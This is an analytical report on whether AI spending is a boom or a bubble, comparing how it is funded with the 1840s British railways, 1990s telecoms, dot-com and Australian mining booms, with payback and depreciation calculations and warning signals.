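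These stated reasons don't prove that AI caused the cuts. Pay growth was already slowing before most companies spent much on AI. A human resources budget pays for the department that recruits and manages staff, a small part of a company's wage bill. A company with weak sales also has an incentive to credit AI for its hiring freeze, because investors will prefer that explanation. Comparing similar companies that spent different amounts on AI would give stronger evidence.

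Companies' staffing plans look milder than the budget figures might suggest. In the Madrona survey, 42% of respondents were rewriting job descriptions while keeping headcount stable, and 27% were hiring more slowly. In Gartner's newest survey, 40% of technology chiefs planned to increase IT staff in 2027, and 37% expected no change.

Even if a company paid for all its AI with savings on staff, the job cuts could be too small to notice. AI companies bill for use by the token, a fragment of text. Bain's *How token economics will change opex* puts spending on tokens at about 1% to 2% of staff costs in software engineering, the field that uses AI most. A firm with 100 engineers could cover that by leaving one or two posts empty. Companies may therefore be paying for AI out of their salary budgets even if employment figures show no mass layoffs.

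### Bain's missing $800 billion

In September 2025, the consultancy Bain estimated how much customers would have to pay by 2030 for AI data centres to be profitable. Bain's *Technology Report* (2025) gives the steps:

1. AI could need 200 gigawatts of computing capacity worldwide by 2030.
2. Building it would take about $500 billion of capex a year.
3. Cloud providers can sustain capex of about a quarter of revenue, so $500 billion of capex requires $2 trillion of revenue a year.
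4. Companies could move all the money they spend on their own computer systems to the cloud. They could also reinvest everything that AI saves them in sales, marketing, customer support and research, which Bain puts at about 20% of those budgets.
5. All of that would still leave the industry $800 billion a year short.

The existing budgets and savings in Bain's sum therefore come to $1.2 trillion. The result depends heavily on the amount of capex and its ratio to revenue. The table, in billions of dollars a year, varies both and holds the $1.2 trillion constant.

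| Capex | Capex as a share of revenue | Revenue needed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25% | 2,000 | 800 |
| 500 | 35% | 1,430 | 230 |
| 500 | 42% | 1,190 | About 0 |
| 700 | 25% | 2,800 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 4,000 | 2,800 |

If cloud providers could tolerate capex of 42% of revenue, existing budgets and savings would be enough. But Bain's capex figure already looks low. The four established firms alone expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, though not all of it on AI, and their spending may reach $1 trillion in 2027.

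Bain assumes that customers pay the AI industry everything AI saves them. This is very generous to the industry, because customers would be no better off for having bought AI. If savings made up half of the $1.2 trillion and customers kept half of those savings, the gap would grow from $800 billion to $1.1 trillion.

In other respects the estimate may be too pessimistic. It leaves out consumers' subscriptions, advertising revenue such as Meta's, and products that don't exist yet. Bain mentions drug discovery and autonomous vehicles as possible sources of revenue. It is also unclear whose budgets the estimate counts. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) describes US companies shifting their budgets, but compares the amount with the revenue needed worldwide. If the $1.2 trillion covers only the United States, customers elsewhere could fill part of the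 gap.

The $800 billion is best read as the amount that has to come from growth, not as a forecast of losses. Bain's *Technology Report 2026* (2026) still lists funding the buildout among the industry's hardest problems. It says operating budgets are moving from headcount to tokens, and AI has to create new sources of growth as well as make existing work more productive.

A newer forecast puts demand much higher. Oxford Economics' *US AI is reshaping the composition of enterprise tech spending* (2026) forecasts that US companies' AI spending will rise from $230 billion to more than $1.75 trillion by 2030, or 22% of their technology spending. US spending alone would then come close to Bain's worldwide requirement. However, the forecast includes software and IT services, whose sellers keep much of the revenue, and spending would have to grow about 66% a year for four years.

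### How long each source of money can last

Technology budgets set a fairly low ceiling on AI spending. If a company spends 9% of its IT budget on AI and increases that spending by 77% a year, the rate in OpenAI's revenue forecast, AI would use up the entire budget in about four and a half years, even with the budget growing by 3.7% a year. That would leave nothing for laptops, networks or any other software. Reallocated IT money can support AI spending at roughly its present level, but not the growth that the labs have promised investors.

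Staff budgets could fund more AI spending than technology budgets, because most companies spend far more on people than on technology. Bain describes a scenario in which tokens take 30% of the combined cost of staff and tokens. For a software team that costs $20 million a year in total, AI spending would rise from about $300,000 to $6 million, and spending on staff would fall by almost 30%. Bain stresses that this is not a forecast.

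Companies will pay that much only if AI does the work more cheaply or better. Bain found that agents already cost more than offshore workers in a few areas. Of the technology chiefs Gartner surveyed, 51% expect AI to increase their total costs over a system's life, and only 36% think they will meet their cost-cutting targets.

Customers can also reduce their bills without using AI less. AT&T reported cutting its AI costs by 90% after it started sending simpler tasks to smaller models. A company that does this keeps most of the labour savings, which leaves less to repay the investment in data centres. Even so, the total bill rose about 2.25-fold in the year to December 2025, because use grew 4.5-fold while the price of a token halved.

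Companies that pay for AI out of profits can keep spending for as long as their boards are patient. Only 6% of BCG's respondents said they would pull back if AI produced no financial benefit within 12 months, which suggests that a few bad quarters would not end the spending. But Anthropic is bound by contracts that run until 2033, well beyond the 12 months in the survey question. Customers can also drop a single supplier more easily than they can give up AI altogether. Madrona found that 77% of companies review their AI suppliers at least every six months or on a rolling basis.

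These surveys mostly cover large companies, so they miss start-ups that buy AI with investors' money. Suppose a start-up collects $100 from its customers and pays a lab $130 for the AI models its product uses. The lab records $130 of revenue, but the start-up's customers supplied at most $100 of it.

Fu and colleagues report that companies on Madrona's 2024 and 2025 lists of leading AI firms raised $366 billion in two years, nearly 90% of which went to OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Databricks. The other 58 that raised money averaged more than $800 million each over the two years, or at least $23 billion a year in total. Even if they spent all of that on AI models, it would equal less than a fifth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of about $130 billion. Their actual share is probably smaller, since they also pay staff, but many other start-ups buy AI as well.

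If investors stopped funding the start-up in the example, it would have to raise its prices, switch to a cheaper model or close. The lab would lose up to $130 of revenue, even though the start-up's customers had been willing to pay $100.

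## How earlier investment booms ended under different kinds of funding

People who worry little about the AI boom usually argue that if AI earns less than investors expect, losses on shares will do limited damage, while losses on debt would do much more. History clearly supports this distinction for housing bubbles, but the evidence for share bubbles is mixed.

### What credit adds to a bust

In *Leveraged bubbles* (2015), Jordà, Schularick and Taylor studied housing and share bubbles in 17 countries over 140 years. They concluded that bubbles fueled by credit booms are more likely than other bubbles to lead to a financial crisis, and tend to be followed by deeper recessions and slower recoveries.

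Their later summary, *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (2016), explains that they counted an episode as a bubble if prices rose unusually far and then fell by at least 15%. They studied every recession from 1870 on, but left out data from 2007 onward so that the Great Recession would not dominate the results. They sorted the recessions by type of bubble and by whether credit had grown faster or slower than average beforehand, and tracked output per person for five years.

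| Type of recession | Output per person after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| No bubble | −1% | +7% |
| Share bubble | −2% | +4% |
| Housing bubble with fast credit growth | Deeper fall than in a normal recession | Still below its starting level |

Output per person was about 3 percentage points lower five years after a share bubble than after an ordinary recession. Whether credit had grown quickly or slowly made no statistically significant difference. Credit mattered a great deal after housing bubbles, when the gap was more than 7 points.

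An AI bust would look more like a share bubble, but these results don't establish that borrowing would do little extra harm. Jordà and colleagues measured bank lending across whole economies, including mortgages, and didn't test what happens when one industry borrows heavily to build. Their explanation for the milder share busts is that few savers borrow to buy shares, while most home buyers borrow to buy houses. In the AI boom, the companies that build the data centres do much of the borrowing, often from bond investors and private credit funds.

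It does not prove that bubbles cause recessions either, because share prices may fall when investors expect a recession. Still, 21 of the 23 financial crises in the sample since the Second World War came with a bubble. More than half of housing bubbles ended in a crisis.

### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

*The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, by the American economist Hyman Minsky (1992), judges how fragile debts are by how much of what they owe borrowers can pay from operating cash flow. A hedge borrower can pay the interest and repay the principal. A speculative borrower can pay only the interest and has to take out new loans when the old ones fall due. A Ponzi borrower cannot even pay the interest, so it must borrow more or sell assets. The name comes from a famous fraud, but a Ponzi borrower in Minsky's sense may be honest.

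Suppose three companies each have operating cash flow of $100 million a year and pay 6% interest. The table shows their position this year in millions of dollars.

| Borrower | Debt | Interest | Principal due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 500 | 30 | 50 | Pays everything and has 20 left |
| Speculative | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 | Pays the interest, then must borrow 960 to repay the loan |
| Ponzi | 2,000 | 120 | 0 | Must find another 20 to pay the interest |

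If cash flow halves to $50 million, the hedge borrower can still pay its interest but only $20 million of its principal, so it becomes a speculative borrower. The borrower that was already speculative can no longer cover its interest and becomes a Ponzi borrower. A rise in its interest rate to 11% would have the same effect, even with unchanged sales. Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity move an economy from hedge finance towards the other two kinds. When many borrowers then have to sell assets at once, asset prices can collapse.

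Amazon spends more than it earns, but it is still what Minsky called a hedge borrower, a firm whose income covers the payments it has already promised to make. It can cut the rest of its spending by building less. OpenAI doesn't have to repay its shareholders, but its current revenue can't cover the computing power it has ordered, so it needs new money almost as much as a Ponzi borrower, which must borrow even to pay interest.

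Minsky also adopted a theory in which total profits in an economy, in the simplest case, equal total investment. A boom can therefore produce some of the profits that make its debts look safe. Suppose a cloud provider buys $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, which keeps about 56 cents of each dollar as profit. Nvidia's profit rises by $5.6 billion at once. If the provider spreads the cost over five years, its own profit falls by only $2 billion in the first year. The two companies' combined profit rises by $3.6 billion before any customer has paid to use the chips. If the provider then stops buying, Nvidia loses that $5.6 billion, while the provider still records a cost of $2 billion a year.

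### British railways and shares paid in instalments

British railway companies in the 1840s sold shares in instalments. Buyers paid a small deposit and promised to pay the rest when the company needed it for construction. By the end of 1845, 186 new railways had listed shares in London. Campbell (2010) calculated in *Bubbles and Leverage* that shareholders had promised these railways £158.0 million but had paid only £15.6 million, enough to build about 18 of them.

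Buying these shares was much like buying with borrowed money. Suppose an investor has paid £2 towards a £20 share. If the value of the full share rises 10%, the investor gains £2, doubling the deposit, but if it falls 10%, the investor loses the deposit and still owes £18. Investors who bought new railway shares in 1845 and sold them on the first day of trading made an average of 107%, after adjusting for the market. Campbell estimates that they would have made only 3% to 7% if they had had to pay in full.

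Railway shares peaked in August 1845, but construction spending peaked in 1847, at 6.7% of Britain's GDP. Shareholders paid for their shares in instalments, so they had to pay most of the money after prices had started to fall. If they refused, the company could sue them or take back the shares. Many probably sold some shares to pay the instalments on others. In the week when a company asked for an instalment, its shares fell by 9.7% on average relative to other railway shares, although part of the fall was temporary. A parliamentary committee named railway investment as one of the causes of the commercial crisis of 1847.

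Railway shareholders were not wildly optimistic at the start. To match the dividend yield of other companies at 1845 prices, the new railways needed to pay dividends of at least 5.3% of the capital invested in them. Established railways paid as much as 7.2% during the boom. But investors failed to foresee how much competition the new lines would bring.

By April 1850, railway shares had fallen 66% from their peak. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) found that established railways had expanded mainly to defend their territory against rivals. During the 1840s, track mileage grew by 205%, passenger numbers by 180% and passenger receipts by 109%, so receipts per mile fell by almost a third. Dividends fell from 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% by the end of 1850.

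Even so, Campbell and Turner don't blame the managers. Companies with larger networks earned better returns in 1850 than those with smaller ones, and a company that had not expanded would have faced even more competition. This supports Harding's argument that spending can make sense as insurance. It also shows that shareholders can lose most of their money when every company spends for this reason.

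### American telecoms and borrowed money

American telecom companies borrowed from bond investors and from their equipment suppliers. According to *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), the boom began in 1997, after changes in technology and regulation had made demand very hard to forecast, and the bust began in 2000.

By late 2001, 121 companies worldwide had defaulted on $74.3 billion of bonds that year, Treasury & Risk (2001) reported from Standard & Poor's data. Telecom companies were 19% of the defaulters but owed 41% of the amount, about $30 billion. Across all industries, 76% of the bonds that defaulted had been issued from 1997 to 1999, so many lenders lost their money within four years.

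WorldCom's default on more than $23 billion of bonds in July 2002 was the largest, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. WorldCom had also committed accounting fraud, so too much borrowing was not the only cause of its collapse.

Euromoney's *Vendor finance the accidental credit investors* counted equipment makers, including Nortel and Lucent, among the biggest and most reckless lenders of the boom. According to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*, Lucent had agreed to lend its customer Winstar $2 billion, and Cisco had agreed to lend Winstar $500 million. Winstar owed Lucent $700 million when it went bankrupt in April 2001.

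Winstar then sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had caused the bankruptcy by failing to provide promised loans (Treasury & Risk, 2001). Lucent had lost a customer and now faced a lawsuit as well as a bad loan. Broadcom's guarantees for Anthropic expose it to a similar combination of losses.

### Dot-com start-ups and new shares

The dot-com start-ups mostly raised money by selling shares, which buyers paid for in full. A start-up with $60 million in the bank that lost $10 million a month could last six months without new investors. If it then closed, its shareholders lost their money, but few lenders had anything to seize. Its suppliers and landlords lost a customer.

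Jordà and colleagues use the dot-com bust as an example of a bubble whose economic consequences were well contained. This is compatible with Aldasoro and colleagues' finding that economic growth fell more after the dot-com boom than after the other investment booms they compare, because they measure the fall from average growth during the boom. The US economy grew by about 4% a year from 1994 to 2000 and by about 1% in 2001, which was a large slowdown but only a mild recession.

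The telecom and dot-com busts happened at almost the same time, and telecom companies had built networks partly for the traffic that dot-com companies were expected to bring. We therefore can't tell how much of the slowdown came from telecom debt and how much from the wealth shareholders lost.

### Australian mining and companies' own earnings

The best-documented boom that companies paid for themselves was in Australian mining, oil and gas. Demand from China pushed up commodity prices in the mid-2000s, and investment in the industry rose from just under 2% of Australia's GDP in 2002–03 to 7% in 2011–12. Between 2003 and 2012, companies spent about 284 billion Australian dollars on projects. They paid for about 80% of this from their own profits, 12% with debt and 1% with new shares, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Funding the Australian Resources Investment Boom* (2013). Private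 companies and governments supplied the rest.

Small exploration companies, by contrast, mostly had no working mine to earn money from, so they funded 73% of their investment by selling shares. The AI boom has a similar division between hyperscalers and labs, although the labs are much larger relative to the companies around them than the exploration companies were.

The large mining companies also borrowed more towards the end of their boom. Commodity prices and cash flow fell from 2011, but investment kept rising because the companies had already committed to projects, so they used outside money to make up the difference. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have reached a similar point in 2026, except that their operating profits are still growing.

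In 2015, after commodity prices had fallen further, the mining industry still used only a modest amount of outside funding, and debt at listed Australian companies remained relatively low, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Trends in Australian Corporate Financing* (2015). Australia avoided a recession until the pandemic in 2020. Low debt probably helped, but so did lower interest rates, a weaker currency and exports from the new mines. Foreign investors owned about three quarters of the listed mining industry, so they bore much of the loss when share prices fell.

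This supports the view that self-funded booms end gently, but it is only one case. The mining companies were also expanding a business that was already very profitable. Meta and Alphabet are using advertising profits to pay for AI, and it is not yet clear that AI can earn as much.

| Boom | Who supplied the money | How they committed it | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Shareholders | A small deposit, with the rest due later | Shareholders, some of whom had to sell other shares |
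| American telecoms | Bond investors and equipment makers | Loans with fixed repayments | Lenders, suppliers and shareholders |
| Dot-com start-ups | Shareholders | Full payment for new shares | Shareholders |
| Australian mining | Mostly the mining companies | Profits as they earned them | Shareholders, mostly foreign |

Railway shares had the largest fall for which these studies give a figure, even though shareholders supplied the money. Investors can therefore get into trouble by promising money they do not yet have, as well as by borrowing. Anthropic is in a somewhat similar position today, because its cash covers little more than half of the commitments it cannot cancel.

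### How large the AI boom is by comparison

In mid-2025, US investment in data centres and factories for chips and other computer equipment was about 1% of GDP. Aldasoro and colleagues found that this was about as large as the US shale oil boom of the 2010s and half as large as the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. The Australian mining boom and Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s were more than five times as large as the US investment, relative to their economies.

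The 1% figure is now out of date. Hyperscalers' capex has been growing by about 70% a year. If US AI investment grew at that rate and GDP grew by 5% a year in dollar terms, AI investment would have reached about 1.6% of GDP by mid-2026 and 1.8% by the end of September. As a rough check, the $730 billion the four established firms expect to spend in 2026 is about 2.3% of the roughly $32 trillion US GDP. That total includes spending abroad and spending unrelated to AI, but leaves out many other companies. The AI boom is therefore probably close in size to the 1990s technology boom, which raised investment by about 2% of GDP.

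After the booms in the comparison ended, economic growth fell by more than one percentage point on average. The end of a boom can slow growth even if investment does not collapse, because growth depends on the change in investment rather than its level.

| AI investment in the following year | Contribution to growth | Change from the boom year |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 2.2% of GDP | +0.6 points | None |
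| Stays at 1.6% | 0 | −0.6 points |
| Falls back to 1.0% | −0.6 points | −1.2 points |

These figures are approximate and somewhat too high for the United States, because it imports many of its chips and part of any fall would hit exporters such as Taiwan and South Korea instead.

Aldasoro and colleagues also found little evidence that investment booms lead to faster growth over the following five years, even when they involve new technology. AI may be an exception, especially if it speeds up research.

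### How losses would spread now

A fall in share prices would reduce spending even if no AI company had borrowed money. US shares are worth more than twice the country's annual output, so a 20% fall would cost shareholders about 45% of a year's output. If they cut their annual spending by 2 cents for each dollar they lost, spending would fall by 0.9% of output. Foreigners own some of these shares, so part of the cut would happen abroad.

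If hyperscalers bought a quarter less from Nvidia, the company would lose about $15 billion in sales every three months. Nvidia could easily survive that, but the contractors that build data centres are financially weaker and might not survive a similar cut.

Losses on loans would spread at different speeds depending on the lender. Most private credit funds lock up their investors' money for about four to eight years, so investors can't all withdraw it in a panic. If a fund has 5% of its assets in AI loans and recovers half of what it lent, it loses 2.5% of its assets, and its investors bear the loss.

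An insurer can absorb only small losses because it owes most of its assets to policyholders. Suppose an insurer has $100 billion in assets, owes policyholders $92 billion, and holds 5% of its assets in AI loans. If it recovers half the value of those loans, it loses $2.5 billion, or 31% of the $8 billion that protects policyholders from losses. It might then stop buying new bonds or sell some it already holds, which would raise borrowing costs even for a hospital or property company that has nothing to do with AI.

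If an AI lab could not raise its next funding round, its suppliers would be hurt too. At OpenAI's latest rate of loss, a $30 billion round would cover less than nine months. Without new money, OpenAI would have to buy less computing power. This would especially hurt Oracle, which has borrowed heavily and depends on OpenAI's payments, so a shortage of equity investors would also become a problem for Oracle's lenders.

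The FDIC, a US bank regulator, listed the withdrawal of the main sources of capital among the causes of the telecoms industry's distress in 2002. Losses in AI could reinforce each other. If AI shares fall, labs may raise less money and rent fewer machines. Cloud providers may then order fewer chips, and chipmakers' shares may fall further.

### Where the comparisons fail

AI chips lose value much faster than railway track or fibre-optic cable. A well-maintained railway line can carry trains for decades, and the owner of a fibre-optic cable can often make it carry more data by replacing the equipment at each end. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. After five years, new chips can do $100 worth of today's work for:

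100 ÷ 1.3⁵ ≈ $27

A five-year-old chip that cost $100 should therefore be worth no more than about $27, and probably less because it uses more electricity than a new one for the same work. If a data centre costs $100 million, with $25 million for a building that lasts 25 years and $75 million for equipment that loses value as chips do, it would be worth about $40 million after five years. The building and the equipment would each be worth about $20 million.

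Chips lose value as they age, so lenders recover less if a borrower defaults. Rising rental prices, like those in early 2026, can help old chips hold their value, but lenders would most likely have to sell them during a glut.

Fast depreciation could also make a glut shorter. Duplicate railway lines stayed in place after the 1840s, and by 1870 dividends had not returned to their pre-crash level. Unused AI chips would be out of date within a few years, so the surviving companies would soon need new ones. An AI bust could therefore hurt lenders more than the railway bust did but end sooner for chipmakers.

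The AI boom also depends on far fewer companies. The 186 new railways could not easily coordinate a slowdown, and several leading railways announced large cuts to construction only in October 1848, three years after share prices had peaked. Two or three hyperscalers could cut orders much sooner, leaving their suppliers less time to adjust, although the hyperscalers would still have to honour signed contracts.

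Companies that used the technology, rather than its producers, drove the 1990s boom. When the boom ended, they had already paid for their computers and could keep using them. Most companies that use AI today rent it, so they can stop paying and leave the cloud providers with the machines.

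## Signals that would distinguish a boom from a bubble

Whether AI companies are worth their share prices depends on profits they have not yet earned, so nobody can observe it directly. Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) suggests watching investment levels, construction timelines, adoption, the price of AI products, competition and public trust. The seven signals below relate more closely to how companies fund AI investment.

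| Signal | What it measures | Favours a boom | Favours a bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue against the cost of the assets | Whether customers repay the investment | Revenue covers running costs, replacement and a return | Revenue grows more slowly than capex |
| Use and rental prices of chips | Whether there is too much capacity | The rent for an existing chip falls by less than 23% a year | Rents fall much faster, or chips stand idle |
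| Chip lifetimes | How long an investment can earn | Chips pay their way for five or six years | Firms write chips off after about three |
| Customer concentration | How many independent buyers there are | Labs account for less of the growth | Labs account for more of it and still need investors |
| Credit spreads and ratings | Whether lenders expect repayment | Only long-term loans get dearer | Short-term loans get dearer too, and downgrades spread |
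| Share valuations | How much future profit buyers have paid for | Profits rise faster than prices | Prices outrun profits, or profits depend on a shortage |
| Response to dearer money | Whether financing costs restrain spending | Firms drop their weakest projects | Firms borrow at any price, or suddenly have to stop |

### What one year's capex has to earn

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a simple condition for AI infrastructure to pay for itself:

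AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ L + running costs + r × K

L is the useful life of the equipment in years, K is the capital invested, and r is the cost of capital. Each year, customers have to pay for a share of the equipment, for the electricity and staff that run it, and for the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

Suppose firms spend $700 billion in one year, about what the four established firms expect to spend in 2026. Suppose also that the cost of capital is 10%, running costs are 40% of revenue, and the equipment lasts five years.

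1. A fifth of the purchase cost is $140 billion a year.
2. A 10% return on $700 billion is $70 billion.
3. The total of $210 billion has to come from the 60% of revenue left after running costs, so revenue must be 210 ÷ 0.6 = $350 billion a year.

If the equipment lasts only three years, the yearly share of the cost rises to $233 billion and the revenue needed rises to about $505 billion. The table gives the revenue needed, in billions of dollars a year, for other assumptions.

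| Useful life | Cost of capital 6% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 459 | 505 | 564 |
| 5 years | 303 | 350 | 408 |
| 6 years | 264 | 311 | 369 |

Depreciation, the share of the purchase cost counted each year, is only 40% of the $350 billion. AI revenue had overtaken depreciation by June 2026, but Elliott (2026), in *The Shit Returns Coming on All This AI Capex*, called that "a very low bar". He thought revenue growth, then about 100% a year, would have to speed up over the next five years for planned capex to earn even a decent return.

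By one count, AI revenue has grown much faster than that. *Madness and mayhem* (Azhar, 2026) puts it at $188 billion in the twelve months to October 2026. The latest annual pace was $345 billion, 4.2 times the level a year earlier and just short of the $350 billion test.

However, the test covers only one year's capex, and the firms build every year. If they spent $700 billion a year for five years, depreciation in the fifth year would be $700 billion, and they would need another $210 billion as a return on the $2.1 trillion not yet written off. Revenue would then have to reach about $1.5 trillion. From October's pace, that would take about a year at the recent growth rate of 43% a quarter, or just over two years if revenue doubled annually.

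The condition is too strict because it requires a return on the full $700 billion every year, even though investors get part of their money back each year. Allowing for that, a steady $308 billion a year would be enough. But the condition also assumes that income from the same machines will stay steady, which is unlikely and makes it too lenient. If income falls by 23% a year as better chips arrive, the machines have to bring in about $463 billion in their first year.

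Not all of the capex is for AI, either. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 75% of hyperscalers' spending goes to AI infrastructure. That would cut the $350 billion to about $263 billion.

Revenue is harder to measure than capex. If a customer pays Anthropic $1 and Anthropic pays Amazon 48 cents of it, counting both payments overstates AI revenue as $1.48. Annualised figures also exceed actual sales when a business is growing quickly. Dubach found that suppliers' annualised figures for 2025 totalled between $100 billion and $135 billion, well above his own count.

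### Azhar's five gauges

Azhar combines several signals in a dashboard. Nolan (2025), in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs*, gives the readings for November 2025.

| Gauge | What it compares | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic strain | AI capex with GDP | Green, worsening |
| Industry strain | AI investment with AI revenue | Red |
| Revenue momentum | AI revenue with its earlier level | Green, worsening |
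| Valuation heat | Share prices with earnings | Amber, worsening |
| Funding quality | Stable financing with riskier deals | Amber, worsening |

Under Azhar's rule, zero or one red gauge means a boom, two call for caution, and three or more mean a bubble. In early 2026, he published *Why $650 billion in AI investment is not a bubble*, which reported two amber gauges and no red ones. Investment had dropped from 6.1 to 4.7 times revenue in five months. That was still worse than the telecoms bubble's peak of just over 4, but Azhar gave more weight to the decline.

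His revenue figure for October 2026 allows a rough update. The five hyperscalers spent about $490 billion on capex in the twelve months to mid-2026. If that kept growing by 70% a year, the total for the twelve months to September was about $560 billion, or three times AI revenue. On this estimate, which leaves out neoclouds, industry strain has roughly halved in a year.

Economic strain, by contrast, has increased. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) puts the four largest spenders' capex at 2.44% of US GDP. It also finds that investment in computer equipment and software of all kinds has reached 5.37% of GDP, above its dot-com peak.

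Changes in definition make the gauges less reliable. The industry strain gauge turned red in 2025 partly because Azhar switched from forecasts to actual figures for the previous twelve months. In early 2026 he put December 2025 revenue at $13.8 billion, an annual pace of about $166 billion, but his November 2026 figures imply an annual pace of about $82 billion in October 2025. Revenue can hardly have doubled in two months, so the figures probably cover different things. The rule also gives every gauge equal weight, although a collapse in funding could end the boom while the other four gauges were green.

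### Why full data centres do not settle the question

Because AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, the rent for an existing chip should fall by about 23% a year (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3) even in a healthy market. A much faster fall would point to a glut, and a slower fall or a rise would point to a shortage.

There was no glut of computing power at the start of 2026. Rents were rising, by about 30% in a few months according to an Epoch AI estimate. Azhar described Microsoft rationing computing power between its cloud customers and its own products, and Amazon losing a $10 million contract because it could not guarantee capacity.

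More recent evidence on prices is less favourable. 许 reported a Bank of America finding that the price of using leading AI models fell by more than 50% between June and September, while cheaper open models gained users. Lower prices reduce margins for any lab whose rent stays the same, unless it serves many more requests with each chip. Supply is also due to grow. In early 2026, Azhar counted 11 to 14 gigawatts of AI-ready capacity in operation and another 40 to 50 gigawatts in the queue, enough to more than quadruple the total. High use today is weak evidence of demand for that extra capacity.

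Busy chips may not be doing much useful work, either. St. Amant and colleagues at Microsoft studied an hour of peak traffic on a system that answers users' requests. Handling short and long requests on separate machines cut the number of chips needed by about half. Such efficiency gains could reduce demand for new chips, or lower the price of AI enough for people to use more of it.

Some chips may not be in use yet. In Morningstar's *GQG*, Brian Kersmanc, a fund manager at GQG Partners, argues that investors can't tell how much of the hardware that companies record as "construction in progress" is earning anything. Meta's total in this category doubled between 2024 and 2025.

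The larger problem is who pays the rent. Suppose a lab rents a whole data centre for $10 billion a year and uses every chip in it. The lab's customers pay it enough to cover $6 billion, and its investors supply the other $4 billion. If the investors stop, the lab can no longer afford 40% of the data centre, even if it keeps all its customers.

Slok makes this argument about the whole industry. He calculated that chip and equipment makers had an average profit margin of 41%, while companies that make models and applications had an operating margin of −59% (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense*). He concluded that investors in the loss-making companies are paying for the chipmakers' profits.

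Slok's conclusion is too strong, because hyperscalers also buy chips with profits from advertising, retail and ordinary cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined losses also fell from about 50 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 43 cents in the third, excluding OpenAI's share-based pay. OpenAI accounted for 95% of the third-quarter loss.

Kersmanc goes further and says that strong chip orders "may actually be the strongest signs" of a bubble, since bubbles often involve real demand in the short term. But if strong and weak orders both count as evidence of a bubble, orders can't help us tell a boom from a bubble. GQG has positioned its funds away from AI infrastructure shares, which has hurt their performance so far.

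Even sales to ordinary customers can be misleading. DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, asks whether customers find today's AI useful or are buying it to prepare for better versions later. He thinks nobody knows. Customers who are only preparing may stop buying if the better versions take too long.

### How long chips earn their keep

A firm that spends $600 on chips and expects them to last six years charges $100 a year against profit. If it expects them to last three years, it charges $200 a year. The cash it paid is the same, but the longer estimate makes its profits look higher.

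In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash, accused hyperscalers of overestimating how long their equipment will last. He estimated that this would understate their costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 and could overstate earnings by as much as 27% at Oracle and 21% at Meta, Nolan reported.

Azhar's evidence suggests the opposite. Six-year-old Nvidia A100 chips were still in service in early 2026 because customers wanted all the computing power they could get. But if new chips improve by 30% a year, the work of a six-year-old chip is worth only about 21% of its original value. A firm that expected steady income for six years could earn far less than it planned, even if every chip kept running.

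A chip is worth running only while its rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep. If those costs stay constant and rents fall with each improvement in new chips, its useful life is:

years = log(starting rent ÷ running costs) ÷ log(1.3)

| Running costs as a share of the starting rent | Useful life |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6.1 years |
| 30% | 4.6 years |
| 40% | 3.5 years |

With running costs of 40%, as in the payback example, a three-year life looks more realistic than a five-year one. The calculation somewhat understates how long chips stay worth running, because switching off one chip does not save the cost of staff or the building. A shortage raises chip rental prices and extends chips' lives, so an old chip that is still busy may show only that supply is tight. A better warning sign would be hyperscalers writing chips down early or shortening the lives they assume.

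### How many independent customers there are

Oracle is the clearest case of dependence on one customer, OpenAI, which has promised it $300 billion. To serve that contract and others, Oracle had taken on nearly $130 billion of debt and $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, Rogelberg reported. Its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in the financial year to May 2026. Amazon depends on AI labs much less, but contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic could still supply up to 38% of its expected cloud growth in 2027.

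Having many customers can make a supplier look safer than it is. *Who's Really Paying for the AI Boom?* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes Bryan Whalen, a bond fund manager, as saying that Nvidia is financing more than 200 companies that buy its products. If 20 of those companies rent computing power to the same customer, such as OpenAI, they could all run short of money at once. A chipmaker that sells only to Microsoft and Alphabet is more likely to be paid than one that sells to 20 indebted neoclouds.

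The stock market also depends heavily on AI. Barclays expects AI to supply 75% of 2027 earnings growth in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies (Rijo, 2026, *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays*). An investor who owns all 500 companies is therefore less diversified than it might seem.

### What lenders charged in 2026

A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays over a government bond of the same length. It gives a rough idea of how likely lenders think a default is:

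yearly chance of default ≈ spread ÷ share of the loan lost in a default

In July 2026, Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds and paid a spread of about 1.2 percentage points on the long-term ones. If lenders lose 60% of a loan in a default, that spread would cover a 2% chance of default every year. Amazon's high credit rating implies a far lower chance, so much of the spread must compensate lenders for something other than expected default losses.

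Bond prices have most likely fallen because so many bonds are on sale. Six large technology companies had sold about $244 billion of bonds by mid-July, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to *测试市场极限！美国6家超大型AI企业今年狂发2400亿美元债券，为何遇冷* (后, 2026). Hindustan Times' *The Quarter-Trillion-Dollar Onslaught of AI Bonds Is Testing Investors' Limits* (2026) also attributed the fall to heavier borrowing than investors had expected. Many pension funds and insurers limit any one borrower to 2% or 3% of their assets. Once they reach that limit with Amazon, for example, it has to find other buyers, however sound its finances are.

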